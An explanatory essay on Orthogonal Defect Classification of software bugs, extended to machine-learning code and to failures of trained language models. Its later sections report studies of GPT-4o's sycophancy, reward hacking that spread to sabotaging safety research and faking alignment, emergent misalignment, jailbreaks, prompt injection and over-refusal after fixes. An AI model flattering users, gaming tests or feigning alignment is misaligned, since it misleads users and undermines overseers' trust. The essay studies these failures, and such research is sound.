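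This matters less for a team's own decisions. In Messmore's division, each project wrote down in advance which triggers it expected to find defects with at each stage. In one example, the plan for function test assigned 70% to tests of single functions, 20% to sequences of actions, 5% to error recovery and nothing to heavy workloads. Anyone reading this plan can ask whether customers will put the product under heavy load, and change the plan before testing starts, without knowing what is normal at other companies. Chillarege and Prasad similarly argue that an analyst can learn something useful about a project without the full range of ODC data.

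Private norms are a greater problem for checking the general theory. To test whether function defects are rare in system test when the design is sound, a researcher would need defect distributions from many projects and separate evidence about the quality of their designs. Companies that have such data have mostly kept them private.

### Why researchers kept making their own lists

Freimut and colleagues praised ODC but decided they couldn't use its list of defect types. They found that the list mainly covers defects in code, so it was hard to apply to requirements and high-level design, and Bosch's function specifications did not resemble ordinary design documents. Instead, they asked developers what they corrected in a specification when they fixed a defect, and turned the answers into types such as logic, quantification and concept.

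Vetro', Zazworka and colleagues (2012), in *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects*, also describe ODC as one of the most widely used schemes before proposing something different. They classified defects by the product qualities they harmed, taking the categories from an international standard that lists six, including functionality, reliability and usability. ODC's impact attribute is similar, and they got the idea from IBM's seven headings for customer impact. But they allowed a defect to harm several qualities at once. This is reasonable, since a crash that stops a customer from placing an order plausibly harms both functionality and reliability, but it gives up the rule that only one value fits each defect.

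Such departures don't prove that ODC failed. Bosch kept the idea of asking about the correction even though it didn't keep the list, and Vetro' and colleagues were asking a different question. But every new list has to be calibrated from scratch, because a company that counts "quantification" defects can't use a norm for "algorithm" defects.

A small company may have very little data for this. Vetro' and colleagues studied a web application that had four developers and about 35,000 lines of code and had been in use since November 2009. When they ran their experiment, in 2011 or soon after, its tracking system contained 78 fixed defects. That is an average of about ten for each of the eight types, and dividing them by stage as well would leave even fewer in each group.

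### Imitating real faults

ODC has had a different kind of success in fault injection, where engineers plant faults in a program to see how the system responds. The results are informative only if the planted faults resemble those that programmers leave in real software. João Durães and Henrique Madeira used ODC to classify several hundred real faults and found that a few types were dominant, so an engineer with limited time can concentrate on imitating those.

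But the ODC types were too broad to specify what a tool should change. A checking defect might be a missing test, a test with the wrong limit or a test of the wrong variable. Durães and Madeira refined the types by describing which piece of the program was missing, wrong or unnecessary. A tool can now imitate the online shop's missing check on quantities by finding an `if` statement that guards other statements and removing it.

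Fault injection relies on fewer assumptions about the scheme than process measurement does. People have to recognise what a correction changed, and the faults they classify have to resemble those in other programs. They do not have to link a fault type to a stage of development or know what share is normal in system test. Researchers can also test the result directly by comparing the failures caused by planted faults with those caused by real ones. The work of Durães and Madeira is therefore good evidence that ODC's types, once refined, describe corrections to code well, but not that a high count of function defects means the design was poor. Function defects are also hard to plant, because a tool can delete a conditional check far more easily than it can undo a design.

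### A lower standard than better software

An operational category must have counts that support an inference someone can check. A team can meet that requirement without proving that its product improved. At Bosch, the process experts' agreement was one such check. Reviewers could have made a stronger one by rereading a sample of old specifications, looking only for the three types that stood out, and counting what they found. Messmore's goals would allow an even simpler check. A team that plans to halve the checking defects found in test can count them in the next release, provided that someone else classifies a sample.

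The published cases therefore support using ODC to decide where to look for weaknesses in a process, provided that someone follows up and investigates them. They give no reliable estimate of how much ODC improves the software, and any promise of a particular reduction in field defects relies on claims by people who already believed in the scheme.

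## Can the scheme classify bugs in machine-learning code?

Ordinary programs fit a learned model's parameters to data. A data pipeline reads examples, such as labelled photographs, and turns them into numbers. A training script sets up the model, then repeatedly measures the error in its answers and adjusts its parameters to reduce it. Both use a library, such as TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, for the mathematical operations. Programmers make mistakes in all three and can describe how they corrected them. That description is enough to assign an ODC defect type.

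A trained model can misbehave even when its code has no bugs, for instance because its training data were unbalanced (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019, *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*). Classifying those failures is a separate problem from classifying code bugs, and a harder one. When the training code does have a bug, fixing it does not fix the model, which keeps the parameters from the faulty run until someone retrains it.

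### Two bugs in a training program

Suppose the online shop trains a model to sort photographs of returned goods into shirts, shoes and bags. The pipeline stores each photograph as a tensor, which is an array of numbers with a fixed shape. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so its shape can be 64 × 64 × 3 or 3 × 64 × 64. The pipeline puts the colours first but the library requires them last, so training stops with an error. The programmer fixes this by adding a line that reorders the numbers.

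This is an interface defect, like the price that the shop program passed in pounds to a module that expected pence. A wrong tensor shape can also come from a different type of defect. If the shop starts selling hats and the programmer forgets to raise the model's number of outputs from three to four, the error message again concerns shapes, but the defect type is assignment because the repair changes one number.

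The second bug causes no error message. The pipeline should skip the first row of the label spreadsheet, which contains column titles, but it skips two rows, so each photograph gets the label of the next one. If the photographs are in random order and the three classes are equally common, only about a third of the labels are right, by chance, and the model has nothing to learn. If the spreadsheet lists 1,000 shirts, then 1,000 shoes, then 1,000 bags, only the last shirt and the last shoe get wrong labels, and the model may work so well that nobody finds the bug. In both cases the programmer fixes the bug by changing a 2 to a 1, so its type is assignment.

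*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) describes a real bug of this kind. A user of the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow had a model for recognising handwritten digits that was right only 10% of the time, no better than guessing. The program rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting this raised the accuracy to 95%.

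ODC classifies these repairs as easily as repairs to the shop's other bugs. It could not classify the error if a clerk had shifted the labels by hand in a spreadsheet. The model would fail in the same way, but the programmer would have no code to correct, and none of ODC's eight defect types describes a repair to data.

### When an assignment defect points to the wrong stage

Some repairs fit a type perfectly well but not the stage of development that the type points to. In the simplest form of training, the script changes each parameter w by a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

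new w = w − η × slope

The slope is the rate at which the error rises as w increases, and η is the learning rate, which the programmer chooses. If the error is w², the best value of w is 0 and the slope is 2w, so each step multiplies w by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.8, and ten steps take w from 1 to about 0.11. With η = 1.1, the multiplier is −1.2, so ten steps take w from 1 to about 6.2, and the error grows with every step.

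Consider a programmer who corrects a learning rate from 1.1 to 0.1. Orthogonal Defect Classification treats this as an assignment defect, which points to coding, but the programmer had meant to type 1.1. Colleagues inspecting the code might object to that value, but they often couldn't choose between 0.01 and 0.001, because the better value depends on the model and the data, and people usually find it by trial. One developer interviewed by Humbatova and colleagues had seen accuracy change by 10% to 15% when the learning rate changed by one or two orders of magnitude. Any weakness is in the design of the experiment, meaning which values the team tried and how it compared them, so a manager who responded to a surge of such defects by ordering more code inspections would waste the inspectors' time.

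It is also unclear when a poor learning rate counts as a defect. Chillarege defines a defect as a necessary change to something the team had agreed was finished, so a team that tries ten values before settling on the best has not corrected nine defects. The count depends on when the team declares its settings final, which many teams never formally do.

ODC's rules for adding and merging types suggest that changing a training setting and resetting a counter should have different types, because the two fixes point to different stages. Alternatively, a company could keep the existing types and use the target attribute to record whether the programmer corrected ordinary code, a training setting or data.

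### Where earlier studies got their categories

Most researchers who studied machine-learning bugs did not use ODC. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025) attributes the many separate taxonomies of recent years to ODC's limitations for modern software. But the first large study stayed fairly close to ODC. In *An empirical study of bugs in machine learning systems*, Thung, Wang and colleagues (2012) labelled 500 bugs from the open-source projects Mahout, Lucene and OpenNLP, using categories that other researchers had compiled from older defect data. They put 22.6% of the bugs under "algorithm/method" and 13% under "assignment/initialization", names that also appear in version 5.11 of ODC. Another 15.6% were "non-functional", which is not an ODC type.

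These bugs were inside the libraries and tools, which are conventional software. *An Empirical Study on Bugs inside TensorFlow* found that TensorFlow's bugs resembled those of ordinary projects such as Mozilla more than those of Lucene. ODC should work about as well for such code as it does for other conventional software.

Programs that use the libraries are a better test. For *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (2019), Islam, Nguyen and colleagues read 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 500 bug fixes on GitHub, and found 970 bugs in programs that used five libraries. They adapted their bug types from Boris Beizer's list and their root causes from an earlier study of TensorFlow programs. In the Stack Overflow posts, data bugs were the most common type, at 26%, and about two thirds of all bugs made the program crash. The two labellers had a kappa close to 0 after labelling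 the first 5% of the posts, 0.82 after a training session, and above 0.9 later.

Two of their root causes, "incorrect model parameter or structure" and "structure inefficiency", would cause problems in an ODC analysis because the same repair can count as either. Both cover badly built models, but the first applies if the program crashes and the second if it performs poorly. ODC avoids this overlap by recording the repair and its effects as separate attributes.

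Islam and colleagues also assigned each bug to a stage of the work, assigning 32% to data preparation, 27% to training and 23% to the choice of model. A manager could use these stages in place of IBM's. But the labellers judged the stage directly from the post, whereas an ODC analyst would infer it from the type of repair. Nobody has shown that the two methods agree.

There is also no reliable norm for the type distribution. Islam and colleagues concluded that bugs on Stack Overflow and GitHub follow a similar pattern, because a statistical test found no significant difference for most categories. The test compared only five libraries, so it could easily miss a large difference. It counted changes in a library's interface as a similar root cause on both sites, although they caused 9% of the TensorFlow bugs on Stack Overflow and 58% of those on GitHub. For Keras, the figures were 7% and 51%.

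### What the taxonomy of deep-learning faults leaves out

Humbatova and colleagues built their own list of faults from the bottom up because they thought the field was too young for a predefined one. They labelled 1,059 posts, corrections and discussions about programs using TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, and then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Their list has five broad categories (model, tensors and inputs, training, use of graphics processors, and use of the library's functions) and 92 detailed fault types. They showed 15 intermediate categories to another 21 developers. For each of 13 categories, at least half of these developers had encountered that kind of fault.

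The taxonomy deliberately excludes ordinary programming errors, such as a loop that stops at the wrong point. When the researchers first inspected a random sample of 100 items from deep-learning projects, 97 were unrelated to the use of a deep-learning library, and most of those concerned generic bugs. This is some of the best evidence that ODC would be useful for machine-learning code, because most of the bugs these programmers fix seem to be the kind that IBM designed the scheme for and that specialised taxonomies exclude.

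The interviews turned up very different problems from the written records. Wrong tensor shapes came up 21 times in the records and five times in the interviews. A shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews but never in the records, and wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once in the records. Programmers ask strangers for help with error messages, but strangers can't supply them with more data. ODC would also miss data shortages if a company classified only corrections to code, because a team can collect more photographs without correcting any code.

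The list also shows how hard it is to know whether categories cover a whole field. Humbatova and colleagues stopped labelling when a round produced no new groups of faults. That round still added 13 detailed types, and the interviews then added 27 more types and two new groups. Each of the 92 types has about four examples on average, far too few for a manager to follow a trend.

### How real are the collected bugs?

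Researchers often work with ready-made collections of bugs rather than a company's records. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025), a survey of defect collections, counts 14 for machine learning, covering applications, libraries and compilers. Jahangirova and colleagues examined 490 bugs from five collections and found 305 suitable for study. They checked whether the faulty code, its fix and its training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 of the 305 bugs (15.4%) met all four conditions.

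ODC classifies a defect mainly by its fix. In the handwritten-digits case, the person who posted the question needed to correct one line. The version of the fix in one collection also changes two layers' activation functions (which transform the numbers each layer passes on) and the number of examples the script processes at a time. An analyst who read the original post would record an assignment defect, while one who read the collection's version might record an algorithm defect or count several defects.

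After dropping the conditions on training data for bugs that concerned only tensor shapes, Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 90 bugs and succeeded with 49. They ran each faulty and corrected program 20 times because training involves randomness. In nine cases from one collection, Defects4ML, the corrected program was not significantly better than the faulty one, so it is hard to call those corrections necessary changes.

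Many fixes also combine several changes. The average was 1.8 changes per bug, and one bug had 13. An ODC analyst therefore has to decide whether a fix that changes both a layer and the learning rate corrects one defect or two. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) counts such a bug once for each distinct fault it contains. This rule is sensible if every change was needed. To check, a programmer could undo the changes one at a time and retrain the model. At 20 runs per change, the bug with 13 changes would take 260 training runs.

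### AIODC

Researchers have adapted ODC to new kinds of software since at least 1998, when Silberman adapted it for mobile robots in *Robot Orthogonal Defect Classification*. Recent studies apply ODC types to code written by language models, not to the code that trains such models. The most direct adaptation to machine learning is AIODC, by Mohammed Alannsary. He posted *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AI-ODC)* in August 2025, and a journal published a revised version in 2026, with the acronym in the title changed to AIODC.

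AIODC makes three changes to ODC. It adds an attribute called AI, adds a fifth severity level called "Catastrophic", and replaces IBM's seven headings for customer impact with qualities from a published model of AI quality, such as trustworthiness and robustness. Alannsary tried it on 42 bugs in Keras programs from the GitHub part of Defects4ML.

| Value of the AI attribute | Definition | Defects | What they were |
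|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Problems with training or test data | 2 | A wrong tensor shape and a missing preprocessing step |
| Learning | Faults in the training process | 18 | Wrong loss functions (the formula for the error), batch sizes, numbers of passes through the data and methods of adjustment |
| Thinking | Faults in inference, logic or decisions | 14 | Wrong network structures, layers and activation functions |
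| Not related | Defects unrelated to AI | 8 | Outdated, missing or wrong calls to the library |

The preprint's abstract mentions one additional attribute for AI, while the journal's abstract mentions three, called Data, Learning and Thinking. The body of both versions defines a single attribute with four values, so the preprint's abstract is accurate. The difference matters because three separate attributes would allow a defect to have up to three values at once instead of only one.

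The boundaries between the values are doubtful. Thinking is meant to cover inference and decisions, but all 14 of its defects are mistakes in how the programmer built the model. A wrong tensor shape counts as Data even though the fix may be in the model. A manager who saw 14 Thinking defects might look for a problem in the running system when the weak stage was network design.

Alannsary did measure agreement between the two people who classified the defects. After two hours of training, their kappa was 0.82, and a third person settled their disagreements. Alannsary does not say whether the kappa is for the AI attribute, severity or both. If it is for the AI attribute, and both people used each value about as often as it appears in the final results, they agreed on about 37 of the 42 defects. With so few defects, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.97. Agreement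 may also have been easier than it looks, because the 42 defects have only 17 different descriptions, such as "wrong layer type", and every defect with the same description received the same value.

The severity results are less convincing. Nine of the 42 defects (21%) were classed as "Catastrophic", although Alannsary reserves this level in Keras for damage that is irreversible, comparable to a risk to life or finances, or impossible to contain. His example is a wrong loss function that makes the model diverge permanently, but a programmer can normally correct the function and train again, losing some computing time. The damage could be irreversible if a medical model had already misdiagnosed patients, but the severity would then depend partly on how people had used the model.

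Alannsary reports that Learning defects were the most common and were "significantly linked" to high severity, but neither version gives a statistical test for the link. Part of the link also follows from the severity grading rules. Their example of a catastrophic defect is a wrong loss function, and loss functions fall under Learning in AIODC.

He also reports that Learning defects mainly reduced efficiency, while Thinking defects mainly harmed trustworthiness and accuracy. His table only modestly supports this contrast. It lists trustworthiness as an affected quality for 10 of the 14 Thinking defects (71%) and 10 of the 18 Learning defects (56%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The classifiers also assigned these qualities using a guide that linked kinds of defect to qualities, so the pattern partly reflects the guide.

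The choice of bugs is another problem. Jahangirova and colleagues excluded 32 of the 100 bugs in Defects4ML, including seven whose faulty and corrected programs did not really differ. Of these 32, 20 were among the dataset's 77 Keras bugs, and some of those 20 may be among Alannsary's 42.

AIODC keeps ODC's defect type and trigger, but the case study reports neither. If Alannsary had reported defect types, the problem with learning rates would probably have shown up at once. Twenty of the 42 defects concern a batch size, a number of passes, a method of adjustment, or a loss or activation function. A programmer usually sets each of these with a single value, so nearly half the defects would plausibly be assignment defects that a code inspection might not have caught.

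Alannsary could not check any inference about a development process, because he had no defect types or triggers and the bugs came from a public collection rather than from one team whose work he could examine. A single team could run that check with its own records. It would classify each correction by type and note whether the programmer had changed ordinary code, a training setting or data. If late changes to settings rose while other assignment defects stayed flat, the team would suspect that its experiment plans were weak. Someone who had not seen the counts could then review the plans to check.

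## Can a trained model's failures be classified by their fix and traced to a training stage?

A language model, which is a learned model that produces text, can misbehave even if nobody made a mistake in the code that trained it. Its developers then have no faulty line to correct, but they can change the examples it learned from, the way they scored its answers, or the instructions it receives in use. Someone could classify those changes as programmers classify repairs. For the counts to be informative, though, five things that ODC assumes about software would also have to be true of trained models:

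- The correction shows what the defect was.
- Each defect has one type.
- Each type points to only a few stages of development.
- The fix removes the defect.
- The normal mix of types is similar from one product to the next.

Developers of language models usually work through most of the following stages.

| Stage | What people do | What a correction might change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Fit the model to a very large collection of text | The documents |
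| Supervised fine-tuning | Train it further on examples of good answers | The examples |
| Preference training | Train it on pairs of answers, with one marked as better | The pairs or their labels |
| Reinforcement learning | Let it attempt tasks, score the attempts and make high-scoring behaviour more likely | The tasks, the scoring or the instructions that go with the tasks |
| Deployment | Put it into a product, with a standing instruction called a system prompt | The system prompt |

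ODC's eight defect types describe repairs to a program and its manuals, so an analyst would need a new list for a trained model, perhaps with one type for each kind of change in the right-hand column. It is unclear whether any such list could work.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

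OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the release, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, traced the problem to reinforcement learning, where the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

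This case supports tracing failures to training stages. The explanation identifies a stage, and the mechanism it gives is plausible because people often like answers that agree with them. One planned remedy, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, also fits that stage.

The evidence for this explanation is less convincing than the mechanism it proposes. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI thought each might have contributed to the sycophancy.

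An invented example shows why such a combination is hard to classify. Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer one point more than a flattering one, and users' ratings give the flattering answer three points more. If the ratings have a share w of the total weight, the honest answer's advantage is

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 3 = 1 − 4w

Training favours honesty as long as w is below 25%. If two changes each add 15 percentage points to w, either one alone leaves the honest answer 0.4 points ahead, but together they leave it 0.2 points behind. The developers could fix the model by undoing either change, and they would then record the one they undid as the cause. Programmers at the online shop could also have fixed the mix-up between pounds and pence in either module, but it would have been classified as an interface defect either way. If one change to the model concerned memory and the other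 concerned ratings, the type of defect would depend on which change the developers undid.

An analyst can learn even less from OpenAI's actual corrections. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. An analyst who classified the failure by the prompt change would trace it to deployment, where nobody thought the problem had started. Restoring the old version showed that the problem had arrived with the update, but doing so would have removed any flaw the update introduced. A software company might also restore an old version in an emergency, but its programmers would normally then find and fix the faulty code, and ODC would classify that repair. OpenAI listed several plans for training, system prompts and testing, but no single correction that an analyst could classify.

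The accounts are more conclusive about why OpenAI missed the problem. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Those tests' results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. ODC's triggers, which analysts use to judge testing, suit this case better than its defect types.

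### Several corrections for one failure

Researchers can test whether a correction identifies a flaw by trying different corrections on the same kind of failure. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models in the study that learned to reward hack on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned with their developers' aims.

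Of the several remedies Anthropic tried, the most reliable was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still hacks, but its bad behaviour doesn't spread. Anthropic also tried further training on human preferences. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this left misbehaviour that appeared only in some contexts.

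Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong and told it about two loopholes. It could end the program before the tests ran or write in the answers the tests expected. They then measured broader misbehaviour with simulated situations, such as one in which the model could frame a colleague to gain influence. They compared three remedies.

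| Remedy | Did the model still reward hack? | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Close the loopholes | No | Low |
| Add an inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning | Yes | About as low as in models that never learned to hack |
| Train beforehand on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable | Yes | Higher than with no remedy |

Loopholes lead to reward hacking, which leads to broader misbehaviour. Closing the loopholes prevented the first step and adding the prompt prevented the second, so both corrections worked. An analyst who saw only the first correction would blame badly built tests, while one who saw only the second would blame inadequate instructions. Their failure counts would therefore depend on which remedy each team preferred.

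In ODC, too, a defect's type can depend on the repair. The shop's division by zero could be a checking defect or an algorithm defect, but both repairs stopped the same failure, and the two types pointed to neighbouring stages. An inoculation prompt, by contrast, stops the broader misbehaviour but leaves the reward hacking in place, so a team that wanted honest solutions to coding problems would not consider the model fixed.

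The stage is easier to identify than the flaw, because both successful remedies changed reinforcement learning. But a team that relied on preference training after reinforcement learning would record its fix at a different stage. If the documents had worked, the fix would have come before the stage in which the model learned to reward hack. The choice of remedy may also depend on the model. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

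### Do different failures need different remedies?

If each kind of failure had its own kind of remedy, the remedy would help identify the failure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and power seeking. Agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce each failure in small open models. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

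The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and one training method dominated for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference training. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the research on each failure, which the agents had read first, so it may not support sorting failures by fix. The agents also changed methods for the same failure. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference training once preference training scored better.

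Different failures had mostly the same proposed fixes. Supervised fine-tuning was the main method in 56% of proposals, preference training in 28%, and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, in 14%. Half of the proposals combined data from templates, public datasets and the model's own answers.

The kind of training did affect how well a remedy worked. In a separate test on sycophancy, agents restricted to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. They closed 18.7% when they could also keep the model close to a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% when they had no restrictions. These figures come from one failure and one run under each condition. Even if they hold up, they show which treatment is stronger, which doesn't necessarily reveal what caused the failure.

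In a further experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It produced about 2,400 examples to treat all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full safety training. The agent had optimised the data against that kind of audit, so the score may overstate the improvement elsewhere. Still, all ten failures received the same fix, so an analyst could not use the fix to tell them apart.

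The study's design also limits what the fixes can show about the failures' origins. Every method gave an existing model extra training, so no agent could change the pretraining documents, even if something in them had caused a model to hallucinate. An analyst who inferred the stage from the fix would therefore place all ten failures late in training, regardless of where they began.

### One flaw in the data and many failures

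Sorting failures by fix has an advantage over sorting by symptom when one flaw causes many failures. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

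These answers might count as three problems if sorted by subject but could count as one if sorted by fix, because leaving out the insecure code would prevent all three. This matches IBM's distinction between a defect and the failures it causes.

It is less clear where the defect is. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that emergent misalignment in such models is governed by patterns of internal activity, which they called persona features. If a shift in the model's general character produces all the bad answers, developers could remove the insecure code or act on the features directly. The first fix would locate the defect in the data and the second in the model, although both address the same misbehaviour.

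Earlier training may contribute too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could be used to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This suggests that the harm done by insecure code depends on what the model had already learned, though it doesn't prove that the earlier stages caused the damage. Jose and Stastny similarly argue that their documents failed because the model already associated reward hacking with misalignment. If they are right, the failure requires both the old association and the new training, and a rule that assigns it to one stage would leave out one of the causes.

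### Missing, extraneous or incorrect?

ODC's qualifier (missing, incorrect or extraneous) is usually easy to determine from a code repair. The same flaw in training data can fit any of the three values, depending on how someone fixes it.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. The data included about 250 examples that correctly rejected false claims about inventors. For instance, the model was trained to answer a question about when James Watt invented the airplane by saying that he did not. After training, the model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

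This error came from the mixture of examples, since no single example was wrong. The researchers could reduce it by removing the rejections or by adding questions with true claims and correct answers. The first fix implies that the 250 examples were extraneous, and the second implies that contrasting examples were missing. Both descriptions are reasonable.

The 250 inventor examples were only part of the cause. They belonged to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to challenge users. When Murray and colleagues left out the rest of the dataset and varied the number of inventor examples, the model became less inclined to contradict true claims in general. In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace a failure to a particular line of code.

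### Fixes that work only on the test

After fixing a program, a programmer can rerun the failing case and read the code to see which other cases the fix covers. Developers can also repeat a test on a trained model, but they can't read its parameters to find out where else it would still fail.

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment. One was to mix the insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, the rate was 25%. With that prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

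The second remedy was to train the model on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code. The model then behaved well on the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues about code. Inoculation prompting, the third remedy, had a similar weakness in the supervised training experiments. The inoculation prompt could later trigger misbehaviour, as could a similar sentence with the opposite meaning. Training the model on its own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

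These remedies often also lowered the rate of misbehaviour when the cues were present. But a developer who closed the defect record after the standard test would count the defect as fixed while users could still trigger it.

Chen and colleagues had agents work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. One agent team's remedy succeeded only on the test it was optimised against. It closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test, but the changes on two other tests for the same failure were 2.0% and −11.9%.

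A fix can also create a new failure. When the agents tried to fix ten failures together in a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues rejected 73 of the resulting models, 69 of which refused harmless requests more often than the original. IBM's reports on faulty fixes show that software repairs can introduce defects too. But programmers can usually limit a repair to one part of the program, while training changes parameters that the model uses for many other tasks.

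### Finding the stage by experiment

The strongest reply to these objections is that developers can find the stage by testing instead of guessing it from the fix. They can save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each stage and find the first one that shows the failure. They can then look for the training examples responsible (data attribution) and retrain the model without them.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a failure in OLMo 2, an open family of models from AllenAI, to preference training. The 7-billion-parameter model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added an innocent instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The checkpoint from before preference training almost never did this, while the model after preference training did it on 7.6% of their test prompts.

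To find the responsible data, they ran harmful and harmless responses through the earlier checkpoint and recorded its average internal activity for each. The difference gave them a direction, v, that represents the harmful change. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they calculated the corresponding difference, v_d, between the preferred and the rejected answer. They then scored each pair by how closely the two directions matched:

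score(d) = (v · v_d) / (|v| |v_d|)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means the pair is expected to push the model towards the harmful behaviour. Many of the highest-scoring pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as better than a refusal. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the preference training.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
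| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-scoring pairs | 2.9% |
| Swap the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 5.0% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 top-scoring pairs | 1.7% |
| Remove all pairs from four AI models that contributed many high-scoring answers | 1.2% |

For the last change, they used a variant of the score that compares each pair with individual harmful prompts instead of their average.

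This is much better evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. The targeted changes reduced harmful responses far more than swapping labels at random, which still reduced them by about a third. A team that tried only random swaps could therefore have fixed part of the problem without finding its cause.

The result is also encouraging evidence that a fix can identify the training stage at fault. Removing pairs would count as a correction for extraneous data and swapping their labels as one for incorrect data, but both point to preference training. The main uncertainty is how far back to trace the failure, since GPT-4o had graded the answers to produce the labels and a manager might sensibly blame the grading instead. Chillarege observed of software that one can always trace a cause a step further back.

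Xiao and Aranguri tested one behaviour in one model family, which they chose because its developers had released the necessary data and checkpoints. A company that trains its own models has both. Ranking all the pairs cost only about $30 in computing, but each test of a correction also required repeating the preference training. The strongest label swap also lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 72.5% to about 68% and made it refuse safe requests more often.

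Other attribution results are less complete. Murray and colleagues traced several odd behaviours in Tülu 3 to its supervised fine-tuning data. For example, the model sometimes wrote unrequested code in reply to formal language. The word "elucidate" occurred about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one coding dataset. But the researchers searched only the fine-tuning data, so they could not have traced a behaviour to any other stage. They also found early signs that reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken what a model learned before.

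*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) ranked training examples by how much emergent misalignment they caused and checked the ranking by retraining. Examples of the same kind differed in their effects, so a label such as "insecure code" doesn't show how much harm an example does.

Attribution methods are also difficult to test on realistic flaws. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that nobody knows the true cause of a behaviour in real training data, so it plants a small set of bad examples among good ones. This tests whether a method can find examples that are bad in themselves, but not whether it could find a flaw like the one in Tülu 3, where each example was correct but the mixture was wrong.

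Reinforcement learning poses another problem because the model produces its own attempts during training, so there is no fixed set of answers to search. Xiao and Aranguri had not tested their method on it, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both attributed their failures to that stage. Developers can still change one reward or close one loophole, retrain the model and compare the results, as Jose and Stastny did. To do this, they need a suspected cause and several runs for each change, because results vary between runs.

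If developers have to do such experiments to find the stage, the type of fix no longer serves its purpose in ODC, which is to indicate the stage. The process becomes closer to causal analysis, with the same advantage in detail and the same effort per failure. But attribution could make it worth asking again where a defect was injected, a question Chillarege and colleagues rejected because programmers could only guess. A developer who has compared checkpoints and retrained the model has evidence, and could record the stage as a separate attribute, along with the experiment that supports it.

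### Is there a normal mix of failures?

Even if failures could be reliably traced to training stages, a manager would have only a list of past problems without a baseline for what is normal. None of these studies provides one for types of fix, but Murray and colleagues compared failures across commercial models. They used an automated search to look for prompts that would provoke a particular failure, then counted how many of the final 75 prompts did so. The results differed greatly among three of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models.

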